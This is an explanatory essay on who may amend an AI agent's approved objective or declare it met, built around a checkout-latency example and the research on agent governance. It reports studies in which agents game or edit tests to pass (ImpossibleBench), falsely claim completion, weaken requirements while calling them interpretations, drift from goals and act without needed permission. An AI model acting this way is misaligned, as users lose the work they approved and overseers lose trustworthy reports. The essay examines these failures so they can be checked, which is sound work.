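# Who may change an AI agent's approved objective or declare it met: the user, an independent reviewer or a policy-bound runtime

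## What it means to amend or close an agent's objective

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, edit files, send messages and act on the results, often through many steps without a person prompting each one. Most stretches of work are short. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. The longest stretches are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Research systems run for days. *Argus* (2026), a report on a system of the same name for long research and engineering tasks, describes six paper-writing projects that took 640 hours in total.

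A user who hands over work on that scale approves an objective based on what he or she knows at the start. The agent then learns things the user did not know. *Argus* observes that a software request often stays underspecified until a first implementation exposes what was missing. A longer request helps only so far. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, points out that users can typically state a goal and the effects they allow, but cannot list in advance every object, circumstance and path the task will involve. So somebody has to decide during the work whether the objective should change, and somebody has to decide at the end whether the agent has met it.

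### The contract

*Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to persistent objectives in its coding agent, gives the example of a shop whose online checkout is slow. The checkout's 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish, is 180 milliseconds. The user asks an agent to bring it below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, a fixed program that times simulated purchases, while keeping the correctness tests passing.

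That request holds an outcome (below 120 ms), a constraint (the tests pass) and a test of success (the benchmark). Together they make up the approved objective, which is what the user accepted before work began or at a later recorded change. The task contract is the written record of that objective, along with the limits on what the agent may touch and spend and the condition for closing the task. Zhu and Wang (2026) formalize this idea in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. Their contract, which the user must supply or explicitly approve, specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, a resource limit, the outstanding obligations and a closing condition. Most users instead write a sentence or two of prose, which leaves far more room for dispute about what they approved.

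Six hours into the job, the agent has reduced checkout latency to 135 ms, but under the contract it has not finished. Four things can happen next, and people easily confuse them.

### Method, clarification, amendment, closure

An agent may change its method without changing its contract. For example, if caching prices gained little, it can rewrite a database query instead. In Zhu and Wang's system, an agent can create, replace and delegate subgoals under one contract, provided each new plan stays within it. A new contract needs the user's authorisation and starts a new execution.

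An agent can change its objective while appearing to change only its method, though. In one of their cases, an agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment under a rule against sending live traffic to unreviewed code. When the agent replans, it replaces the completion condition with "production responds" and leaves out the review. Every action in the new plan is on the list of permitted actions, so only comparing the plan with the contract reveals that the objective has changed.

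A clarification establishes what the user already meant, so it leaves the objective unchanged. For example, the user may be asked whether "the correctness tests" include the ones that run only at night, and the answer is added to the contract. If the agent answers the question itself, it may change the objective. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe an agent that had to write a function for repairing failed data fields "while preserving structured fields". It first considered a design that did this, then chose another that could overwrite those fields, remarking in its reasoning that the choice was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. The agent treated its choice as an interpretation of the requirement, but in effect it had weakened the requirement. An interpretation that happens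 to suit the agent is poor evidence of what the user meant.

An amendment changes the outcome, a constraint, a limit or the test of success in the agent's contract. Some amendments are refinements, which make the objective more exact without permitting more or demanding less, such as a new requirement for five consecutive benchmark runs below 120 ms. Others relax the test of success or widen the agent's remit, which is not necessarily bad. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, imagine a support agent that has to find out why one person cannot log in. Looking up flags on the account is part of the job, but rewriting the password rules for other users in the organisation is a new objective that nobody authorised. The same rewrite would be routine if an administrator had asked for it, so the fault is the missing approval, which inspecting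 the action alone would not reveal.

Closing an objective ends the task and records a verdict. Even fairly simple products treat closing an objective as separate from amending it. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, one command rewords the objective without changing its status, and another marks the objective as achieved.

### The closing verdicts

An objective is "satisfied" only when the whole contract holds, including its constraints. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as patient advocates in simulated cases based on real ones, with tasks such as arranging a walker or a clinic appointment. In 921 runs the agent reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those it broke a rule on the way, most often by acting without a necessary permission. A reviewer who checked only outcomes would have wrongly closed those 254 runs as satisfied.

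"Impossible" means no permitted method can meet the contract. Six hours of work ending at 135 ms do not prove that. "Blocked" means the agent cannot continue until something outside its control changes, for example because the benchmark server is down or the query it needs to alter belongs to another team. "Cancelled" means the user has called off the work and, as Zhu and Wang stipulate, is not evidence of success.

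"Out of budget" means only that the agent has used up its time, money or permitted steps. It is the verdict most likely to be mistaken for "satisfied", because the work stops, the agent hands something over, and 135 ms is much better than 180. If six hours was the limit, the checkout still misses its target, and another two hours might have brought it to 119 ms or made no difference. An agent can also meet the target but run out of steps before it notices. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, recorded 69 attempts that hit a budget limit before the agent claimed success or failure. It counts these separately from wrong claims because a forced stop leaves the agent's judgment unknown. It is sensible to record that the budget ran out and leave the question of success to a separate check.

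### Proposing, deciding, enforcing

Each of these events involves three powers, which are proposing, deciding and enforcing. Proposing means suggesting that the target should be 140 ms, or that the work is finished. Deciding means accepting or refusing the suggestion. Enforcing means making the decision hold by keeping the old target in force, stopping actions that serve a rejected one, or sending the agent back to work if it claims to be done too early. Zhu and Wang give each power to a different component. The agent proposes a change with supporting evidence, a separate checker decides on it, and a gate at the point where actions take effect lets through only what the checker has allowed.

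It makes sense to let the working agent propose changes to its objective, because it has seen the work firsthand, for example by watching a benchmark run forty times. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, allows an agent to suggest extensions and ask for confirmation. The agent fails the test if it reinterprets the goal or closes the task under a new objective without authorisation.

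Agents may need prompting before they propose changes to a task. Just before a coding agent wrote any code, Wang and Zhang told it to act as an adviser to the people who had written the task and might revise it, and to report every place where it had decided to handle a requirement differently. It then had to check each of those choices against the original text. The agent passed 49.6% of 113 programming tasks, against 43.4% without the procedure. When they asked for the same report but left out the adviser's role, the gain disappeared. These are single runs and the gap is only seven tasks, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. It is plausible, though, because an agent that has convinced itself a choice is right may see no deviation to admit but still be willing to suggest a revision.

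The power to decide is the contested one. By default the working agent has it. The agent stops when it judges that it has finished, and unless something prevents it, it works to whatever reading of the objective it has arrived at. Three candidates compete with that default:

- The user, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works, who approved the objective and lives with the result.
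- An independent reviewer, a person or model that did not do the work. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, a user can set a goal whose completion a second model judges.
- A policy-bound runtime, the software around the agent, which permits, refuses or suspends steps by rules fixed in advance, whatever the agent says.

The party best suited to amend an objective may be the wrong one to close it. One party can also make a decision while another enforces it, and this split is often necessary. For example, a user who refuses the 140 ms target achieves little if nothing stops the agent from working towards it anyway.

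### Three proposals at 135 ms

Suppose the agent, stuck at 135 ms, now asks for a change to the contract. It might ask for any of three.

The agent could ask for a target of 140 ms. This would change the outcome, and because the checkout already runs at 135 ms, approving the request would immediately complete the task. The checkout would be a quarter faster than before instead of a third faster. Many shops would consider that a fair result, but it is not the one the user approved.

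The agent could ask to drop a slow test from the correctness suite, which would alter a constraint. Suppose the test covers a final stock check just before payment, and the check adds about 20 ms to a purchase. The agent has to keep the check as long as the test is in place. Without the test, it could delete the check, reach about 115 ms and meet the unchanged target. The contract would then allow the shop to sell goods it does not have. Of the three requests, this one looks the most routine, because engineers often remove slow tests for harmless reasons.

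The agent could also ask to measure on a different benchmark. This would change the test of success, even if the target stayed "below 120 ms". If the new benchmark simulates smaller baskets, the existing code might pass without any changes. But the request could easily be right. The old benchmark may simulate a kind of traffic that the shop no longer gets, in which case hitting 120 ms on it wouldn't help customers.

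Such requests fit the four types of reasons that Wang and Zhang identify for coding agents settling for less than a requirement. A 140 ms target is a "lowered standard". A new benchmark can be an "intended reinterpretation" of checkout latency. Dropping the test could be "narrowed scope" if the agent argues that stock never runs out in the last second before payment, or "perceived conflict" if it argues that the test and the target cannot both be met. The agents they studied acted on these reasons without asking anyone, whereas an agent that makes a request at least gives someone the chance to refuse.

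Suppose the agent defends the 140 ms target by explaining that 120 ms was never attainable, because the outside payment provider alone takes 125 ms. The agent may have discovered a real limit, or it may have run out of ideas. Either way, the user receives the same code, the same 135 ms result and much the same explanation. *Argus* treats this as the central obstacle to letting agents revise their objectives, because the finished product doesn't show whether a revision was justified or an excuse for failure. A system that allows revisions without solving this problem invites goal drift, in which the objective the agent pursues gradually moves away from the approved one, without an authorised amendment, and towards whatever the agent can finish.

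Evidence that could separate the two cases has to come from somewhere other than the product. The claim about the payment provider can be checked this way, since anyone can time the provider again. A claim that further gains "would not justify the added complexity" is much harder to check. There is no general rule for separating the cases. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds several proposed measures of goal drift, all of them early and none standard. It is still an open problem to test whether an agent is adapting properly, by reordering its priorities on new intelligence, or drifting, by pursuing a wrong reading of its orders.

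### Four ways to be wrong

Whoever decides can make two mistakes about amendments and two about closures.

Approving a bad amendment gives the user less than they asked for, or something riskier, with formal approval. Refusing a good one keeps the agent working on a target that is unreachable or not worth reaching. If the provider really does take 125 ms, for example, every further hour of work is wasted. A decider who refuses every amendment never makes the first mistake, but makes the second whenever a good amendment is proposed. The frequency of either mistake is hard to measure because counting them requires a way to tell good amendments from bad ones.

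False completion means closing an objective as satisfied when the agent has not met the approved objective. Reviewers for Vasudevan and colleagues found 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of them, or 32%, came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. The reviewers agreed only moderately on how to label the reports, so the share is approximate. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, only 219 reached the limit on actions, while 744 ended because the agent declared an end with required work still open. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, also reports that agents that stopped before their time was up tended to overestimate completion.

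An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep an objective open after the work is finished. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested models in a simulated house, where an agent might switch on the lamp as asked and then go looking for it. Two of the models reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But one reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes and the other in only 17.4%, largely because the weaker one kept going until its steps ran out. A code repository differs from a simulated house, but the same problem applies there, since an agent that has reached 118 ms and does not stop will keep editing a checkout that works.

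The mistakes also interact. If someone with the authority to do so approves the 140 ms target, closing the task at 135 ms is no longer a false completion. The verdict is accurate and the record is in order, and the whole loss comes from the amendment. A strict check on closure can't prevent this because it compares the work with the contract as amended, so anyone who can relax the target can, in effect, also declare it met.

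## Letting the working agent decide, and what goes wrong

Leaving both decisions to the working agent has advantages, starting with the fact that it has seen more of the work than anyone else. By the sixth hour on the checkout, the agent has read the code, run the benchmark dozens of times and seen several ideas fail. Anyone else judging the result would have to learn much of that first. The agent can also decide immediately, whereas waiting for a sleeping user can delay a finished task until morning.

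Using a judge other than the working agent also costs money. In March 2026, Anthropic described giving the same request for a program that makes retro video games to a single agent and to a team of three agents that planned, built and tested it. The team cost more than 20 times as much. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two members of Anthropic's applied AI team, puts the cost of the three-agent run at about $200 for some six hours of work. Part of that paid for a more ambitious program, so checking alone would have added less to the cost.

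Letting the working agent decide can work well. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes giving the company's coding agent, Codex, an empty repository and asking for a design tool. Codex worked uninterrupted for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The employee had fixed the target in a file that Codex could reread, with a list of checks headed "Done when", and Codex had to repair any failure before moving to the next milestone. The employee calls the result testable but not ready for production. This was one run, reported by the company that sells the agent, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. The result also owed much to the file, because Codex decided when each milestone was done, but a person had already settled what the finished tool had to do.

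Developers are giving newer models more discretion. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advised replacing rules with the model's own judgment. One of its examples is how many comments to write in code, a much narrower decision than whether a job is finished.

### How Codex Goals works

OpenAI has turned the default into a product feature called Goals, which is the source of the checkout example. The user types a command followed by the desired outcome, or describes the work and lets Codex draft the goal, which OpenAI advises tightening before activation. *Follow a goal*, a shorter OpenAI guide, also describes a quicker route, in which the user talks the work over with Codex and then asks it to set a goal and start. A user who does that has approved the conversation but not the wording of the goal, which Codex chose and will later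 measure its work against.

Codex stores an active goal with its thread, meaning one continuous conversation and its history of files, commands and results. The goal applies only to that thread. Its record holds the objective, budget, progress so far and status (active, paused, complete or budget-limited), so the original objective stays in place after a failed test or a long detour.

When the agent finishes a turn, the software starts another only if the goal is active and within budget, the thread is idle and no message from the user is waiting. The agent therefore receives a user's correction before the next automatic turn, and an interruption pauses the goal. To keep the agent from producing text without doing any work, the software does not start the next automatic turn if the agent used no tools in the last one.

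The agent's instructions require it to audit its work before declaring completion, by comparing the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. The checkout fails this audit at 135 ms, and also at 115 ms with a broken correctness test. If the budget runs out first, the goal counts as budget-limited rather than complete, and the agent stops substantive work, summarises its progress and any obstacles, and names the next useful step.

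OpenAI lets the model start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system may pause, resume or clear it, or move it to budget-limited. The agent therefore cannot extend its own budget or revive a goal that the user has stopped, but it can end the task by declaring it a success. In its shorter guide, OpenAI tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, and that they need not monitor it.

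OpenAI's principle is that evidence determines whether a goal is complete, but the working agent both gathers and interprets that evidence, and OpenAI describes no second reviewer. This matters little when the test is a score on a fixed benchmark, but it matters more in OpenAI's own research example, where Codex tried to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on trading strategies learned by neural networks. An exact reproduction was impossible because the original random seeds, training data and saved models were unavailable. Codex rebuilt what it could, and OpenAI honestly describes the outcome as partial and approximate. But the goal set no numerical threshold for a close match, so the agent had to judge which results were close enough.

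As of June 2026, neither guide said who may edit a goal already under way. The commands they list let the user view, pause, resume and clear a goal, but not reword it. OpenAI advises users to "tighten the goal" if progress reports become vague, which implies that the user can change it, at least by clearing it and setting another. Neither guide said whether the model's power to start a goal lets it replace an existing one. An agent that could both amend a goal and mark it complete could change "below 120 ms" to "below 140 ms" and then declare the goal met, and the audit would not stop it.

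### Declaring victory early

The best-known account of agents declaring their work finished too early is Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). A harness is the software and instructions around a model that make it a working agent. Anthropic repeatedly ran Opus 4.5, one of its strongest models at the time, on a request to build a clone of its chat website, claude.ai. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project takes several sessions, and each one begins with no memory of the last. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and leave features half built. Later in a project, the agent in a new session would see that some features already worked and declare the whole job done.

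Agents also marked individual features as complete without testing them properly. They ran small tests of the code or sent a request to the server, but didn't notice that the feature failed when somebody used it in a browser.

Anthropic's remedy was to have a first agent expand the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and all initially marked as failing. Later agents work on one feature at a time and are instructed to change only the field that records whether it passes. Anthropic also suggests reminding agents that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable" because it could leave functionality missing or broken. The working agent is therefore not allowed to change the objective, but it still decides when each feature has been met.

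The restriction is only an instruction, though. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format does not itself prevent a destructive edit.

A frozen list also preserves mistakes. An agent writes the list, and few users will read 200 entries before work starts, so an error can enter it without anyone approving it. Wilson says the list could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. If no one may amend the list, an agent that discovers an error still has to implement it.

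Anthropic does not report how often its agents declared work finished too early. It does report that giving the agent browser tools improved performance dramatically, because the agent could then find bugs that were not obvious from the code. Features that relied on one kind of pop-up window stayed more prone to bugs, since the browser tool could not show those windows to the agent. Evidently, agents declare some work finished too early because they cannot observe what is wrong with it.

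Newer models are less prone to at least one cause of early stopping. Anthropic's March 2026 account says that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared what it thought was the limit of its context, the text it can process at once. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, although Prabaker dates the improvement to the next model, Opus 4.6.

Agents' tendency to overrate their finished work has lasted longer. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work would praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in matters of taste, such as page design, but it also appeared in work with a definite right answer. The game-making program that the single agent built looked plausible, but when someone tried to play a game, characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls.

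A separate evaluator helped, but how much depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it caught meaningful faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the building agent handled many of the same kinds of task well on its own, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those tasks, though it still helped with the hardest parts. These are one engineer's observations from a handful of builds. If they hold more widely, whether an agent can be trusted to declare its own work finished depends on the model and on how difficult the task is for it.

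### Passing a test that is wrong

An agent may declare a task complete out of overconfidence, but it may also be able to tell that its work breaks the instructions and submit it anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a way to detect the second case. The researchers took programming tasks from two established benchmarks, 349 from real software projects and 103 shorter puzzles, and used a model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one puzzle, the correct count is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. No honest solution could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

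Each task came in two versions. One changed a single expected value in the tests, and the other kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. On the tasks from real projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of those with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short puzzles with a changed value. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models cheat.

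The researchers then varied the agents' access to the tests. With read-only tests, agents still solved ordinary tasks well and could no longer pass by editing a test. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly in that way. Some cheating remained because an agent can fit its code to a wrong test without editing the test. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. In the checkout example, making the correctness suite read-only would stop the agent from deleting the slow stock test, but it would not guarantee that the stock check still worked for real purchases.

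Letting agents report a faulty task made a larger difference for some models. In the main experiment, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to try again, up to a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents flag a faulty task for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

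Software that sends an agent back to work whenever it stops short of success can encourage the agent to claim success falsely, unless the software also accepts "impossible" and "blocked" as verdicts. OpenAI recommends that every goal include a condition under which Codex can stop and report that no defensible path remains. Real test suites also contain mistakes, so an agent may need this option even when nobody has deliberately made the task impossible.

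### Drifting without a decision

In the cases so far, the agent declares the work finished, and someone could check the claim at that point. With goal drift, there may be no such point, because the agent never announces that its goal has changed.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit. Over the following trading quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. None of these messages told it to change its goal. The researchers compared the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal with the share it put there in a run without pressure:

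drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invested 80% of its budget in matching stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

The researchers tested four models from 2024. When the profit goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When emissions were the goal and profit was the temptation, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the competing one significantly reduced drift in every case. In the hardest setting, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

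In another version, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money now to cut emissions later. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted from its original goal after it should have switched back. This may be the more worrying result, because long projects include many temporary goals. An agent that spends five hours on caching to speed up a checkout could keep improving the cache after the improvements stop helping customers.

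Scores like these don't reflect how newer models behave. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on later systems, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps.

The researchers then gave the later models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the original goal. In a harder version that included a change of goal, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited. A second simulation, of an emergency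 room, showed that the size of the effect also depended heavily on the setting.

Coding agents also inherit records, because each session continues from the last and a cheaper model may hand over to a stronger one. The comparison is loose, since the experiment filled the new model's context with the old agent's actions, while a coding harness usually passes on notes and code. But the experiment is still a good reason to keep the approved objective separate from the progress notes. The Anthropic harness that Prabaker and Wilson describe does this by regularly giving the agents the original specification again.

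Agents can also fail to adopt authorised amendments. Menon and colleagues rewrote the standing instructions halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well. The researchers didn't send a message about the change, so a model could easily have missed it. A user who edits a task contract should therefore tell the agent about the change and check that its next actions follow the new version.

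### Poor judgment, bad incentives or unclear objectives

Three explanations fit parts of this evidence, and they call for different remedies.

Unclear objectives explain much of what goes wrong. In the short puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. The loosest instructions told the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that satisfied the tests had obeyed one of two conflicting orders, so "cheating" is a harsh word for it. Clearer instructions also helped in the drift experiments, but less consistently. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only once the instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already held, while most other models improved little or not at all.

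Clear wording does not always prevent cheating, however. On the tasks from real projects, stricter instructions told GPT-5 to stop if a test was flawed, but it still found a way to pass 54% of the time, down from 66%.

Poor judgment is the most likely explanation for the untested features and the unplayable game, because better tools for observing the result helped. Some of the household agents that Chen and colleagues tested kept working after completing their task, which supports this explanation because an agent gains nothing by failing to notice that it has succeeded.

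Poor judgment explains GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible tasks much less well. When the researchers gave it a way to flag a faulty task, its cheating rate fell to 9%, so it could evidently recognise many of the contradictions. Something had made a pass preferable to an honest failure. Training is an obvious possible cause, since developers train coding models partly by rewarding solutions that pass tests. Zhong and colleagues also found that models tended to cheat more when they had more tools, and suspect the reason is that developers mostly train them that way. But the researchers did not vary the training, and the pressure could equally have come from the experiment itself, which kept rejecting every answer except a pass.

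An agent's own explanation probably won't show which cause was at work. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that matched a wrong test and contradicted the task, and justified it as preserving "backward compatibility" with older software. The researchers could not tell whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the requirement. A user who reads an agent's claim that 120 ms was never attainable faces the same difficulty.

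A clearer contract is the remedy that takes the least effort, and it is worth trying first. Better tools can correct some errors of judgment. Neither is enough if training has taught the agent to prefer a passing result, because the same agent interprets the contract and uses the tools.

The case for letting the working agent decide is therefore stronger for declaring an objective met than for changing it. An agent can reasonably close a task when the test is a number it cannot alter and a mistake is easy to undo. No comparable test limits how it changes the objective, and an agent with both powers can turn any shortfall into a success by lowering the objective and then declaring it met.

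## The case for the user

The obvious remedy is to take both powers away from the working agent and give them to the user. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The objective exists to serve the user.
2. No written objective covers every case that may come up.
3. Whoever bears the result should decide the cases that the objective does not cover.
4. Amendment and final acceptance therefore belong to the user.

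The shop wants a latency of 120 milliseconds only because slow checkouts lose sales, or because it has promised that figure to a partner. The contract records the number, but often only the user knows the reason for it.

### Why written objectives have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies decades of legal and economic research on incomplete contracts to the objectives people give AI systems. One of its examples is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means the agreement to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

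Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, because working it out in advance would have taken too much effort, or because no court could check whether a condition had been met. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. A user who doesn't yet know how long the payment provider takes has good reason to do this. But people sometimes leave a gap for a third party, such as a judge, to fill later with better information. So the fact that gaps exist doesn't show that the user should fill them.

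Many gaps in an objective don't need anyone's decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, because law and custom imply a term against breaking things. An agent that stopped to ask about every such case would be useless. In other versions of the example, the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, or the vase is sacred to those same patients. Custom gives no easy answer in those cases, so somebody has to decide whether the boxes or the vase matters more.

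### Who decides what the contract leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

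By the same reasoning, the shop decides whether a faster purchase is worth occasionally selling an item that has run out, because the shop owns the checkout. But its right to decide has limits. Grossman and Hart note that a firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, and the shop's approval likewise doesn't cancel what it owes its customers.

In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers each put in effort that no contract can specify. Control gives a manager a better share when the two renegotiate later, so it encourages that manager's effort and discourages the other's. Grossman and Hart therefore argue that control should go to the side whose effort matters more, not that owners should decide because they bear the result. An AI agent has no share to protect, so giving the user control would not obviously discourage the agent's effort. But the model's central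 trade-off depends on having two self-interested parties, so the model supports user control only by analogy.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives an example closer to the user's position. A yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 three ways, receives 80 and doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 only with him, receives 120 and learns it. The skipper might also be able to add 240 by spending 100 to learn the history of the local islands. In that case, the tycoon is the only one of the three whose ownership leads both the chef and the skipper to learn. He should own the yacht even though he makes no such investment himself, because the service is worthless without him. A user is in much the same position,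 since a faster checkout is worth nothing if the shop won't use it.

Hart and Moore also point out that control of an asset and a claim on its profits often go together but don't have to. This literature therefore doesn't prove that whoever bears the result should hold the right to decide, and it can even support giving that right to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that if the agent's unspecified decisions matter most, the best solution may be to sell the agent the business, so that a human agent gains or loses by their own choices. They see the equivalent for an AI system as giving it people's true values instead of a narrow target. But they also consider building in a community's norms as impossible as writing a complete contract, so this is not a practical basis for trusting the working agent.

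*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) offers more direct support. It divides decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen argue that when the people who initiate and implement decisions don't bear most of the financial result, organisations survive by having someone else ratify and monitor them. If only one person or a few people bear the result, they can ratify and monitor the decisions themselves. With one user and one agent, this means the agent proposes amendments and does the work, while the user approves the amendments and checks the outcome. Fama and Jensen were explaining how human organisations control conflicts of interest, but an agent that lowers its objective and then declares it met creates the same problem for the user, whether or not it has interests of its own.

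### The right to decide and actual control

A user can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a subordinate looks for a project to propose to his superior, who may also study the options herself.

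Let B be her gain from the project she would choose if she understood the options. Let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, so that α = 1 means they want the same thing. She understands the options with probability E, and he does with probability e. Leaving out the cost of studying them, her expected gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The first term covers cases where she understands the options and picks the best one. The second covers cases where only he understands them, and she approves his proposal because a project chosen blindly could be much worse.

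Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, e is 0.9 and E is 0.2. She makes a real choice 20% of the time and rubber-stamps his proposal 72% of the time, for an expected gain of 63.2. If she gave him the right to decide and kept only the right to suggest, her gain would be 56. Her formal authority is therefore worth 7.2, and the general formula for its value is:

E × e × (1 − α) × B

Doubling a person's chance of understanding the options doubles the value of her authority, which has no value if she never understands them. This calculation holds both people's efforts fixed, but it captures Aghion and Tirole's point that authority over a decision matters only when both sides are informed.

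They also find that being well informed has a drawback. A superior who often overrules her subordinate discourages him from looking for good projects, so she may do better by knowing less. It is unclear whether this applies to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this possibility only for future systems that might act strategically against human control, and call the implications speculative. If a coding agent works just as hard when the user may refuse its proposals, the user has no reason to stay uninformed.

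Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and several superiors who must agree. All of these are common in long agent runs. They also mention external thesis examiners, who see a thesis only once it is finished and by then usually have to accept it. A user who first looks at a 25-hour coding run when the agent says it has finished is in much the same position.

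### Building approval into the software

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended that users approve an agent's most consequential actions. They asked how the company deploying the agent could give users enough context to understand what they were approving, and warned that users with many approvals to get through can give little thought to each.

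*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, describes how a developer can build such approvals. Both documents mainly cover actions such as payments and deletions, but the same approval mechanisms can handle changes to an objective and decisions that it has been met.

The user's approval should name the exact change, because if the user approves only "a more realistic target", the agent chooses the number. In the simplest arrangement AWS describes, the agent pauses before a specific operation, and the application shows the user the operation's name and exact values to approve or reject. For an amendment to the objective, the application would show the old wording beside the new, such as "below 120 ms" beside "below 140 ms".

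AWS also allows standing approvals for routine operations, provided each is limited to a specific command, form of input or resource. It advises against approving a whole class of operations without such limits. Permission to "adjust targets as needed" would be this kind of broad approval, and would let the agent amend its own targets.

Pausing for input suits a user who is present. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe software that pauses the relevant action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. They know of no commonly adopted protocol for this. In one of their tests, a simulation of supply chain management, the software paused for review an average of 9.3 times per run. A script approved every request, so the test shows that the pauses work but not that a person would decide well at each one.

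If the user is asleep, the software can save the approval request and wait until they can answer. In one AWS design, the workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies the waiting task. A separate application shows the reviewer the request, then uses the token to return the answer and resume the workflow. AWS advises saving the full context before notifying the reviewer. This includes the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted.

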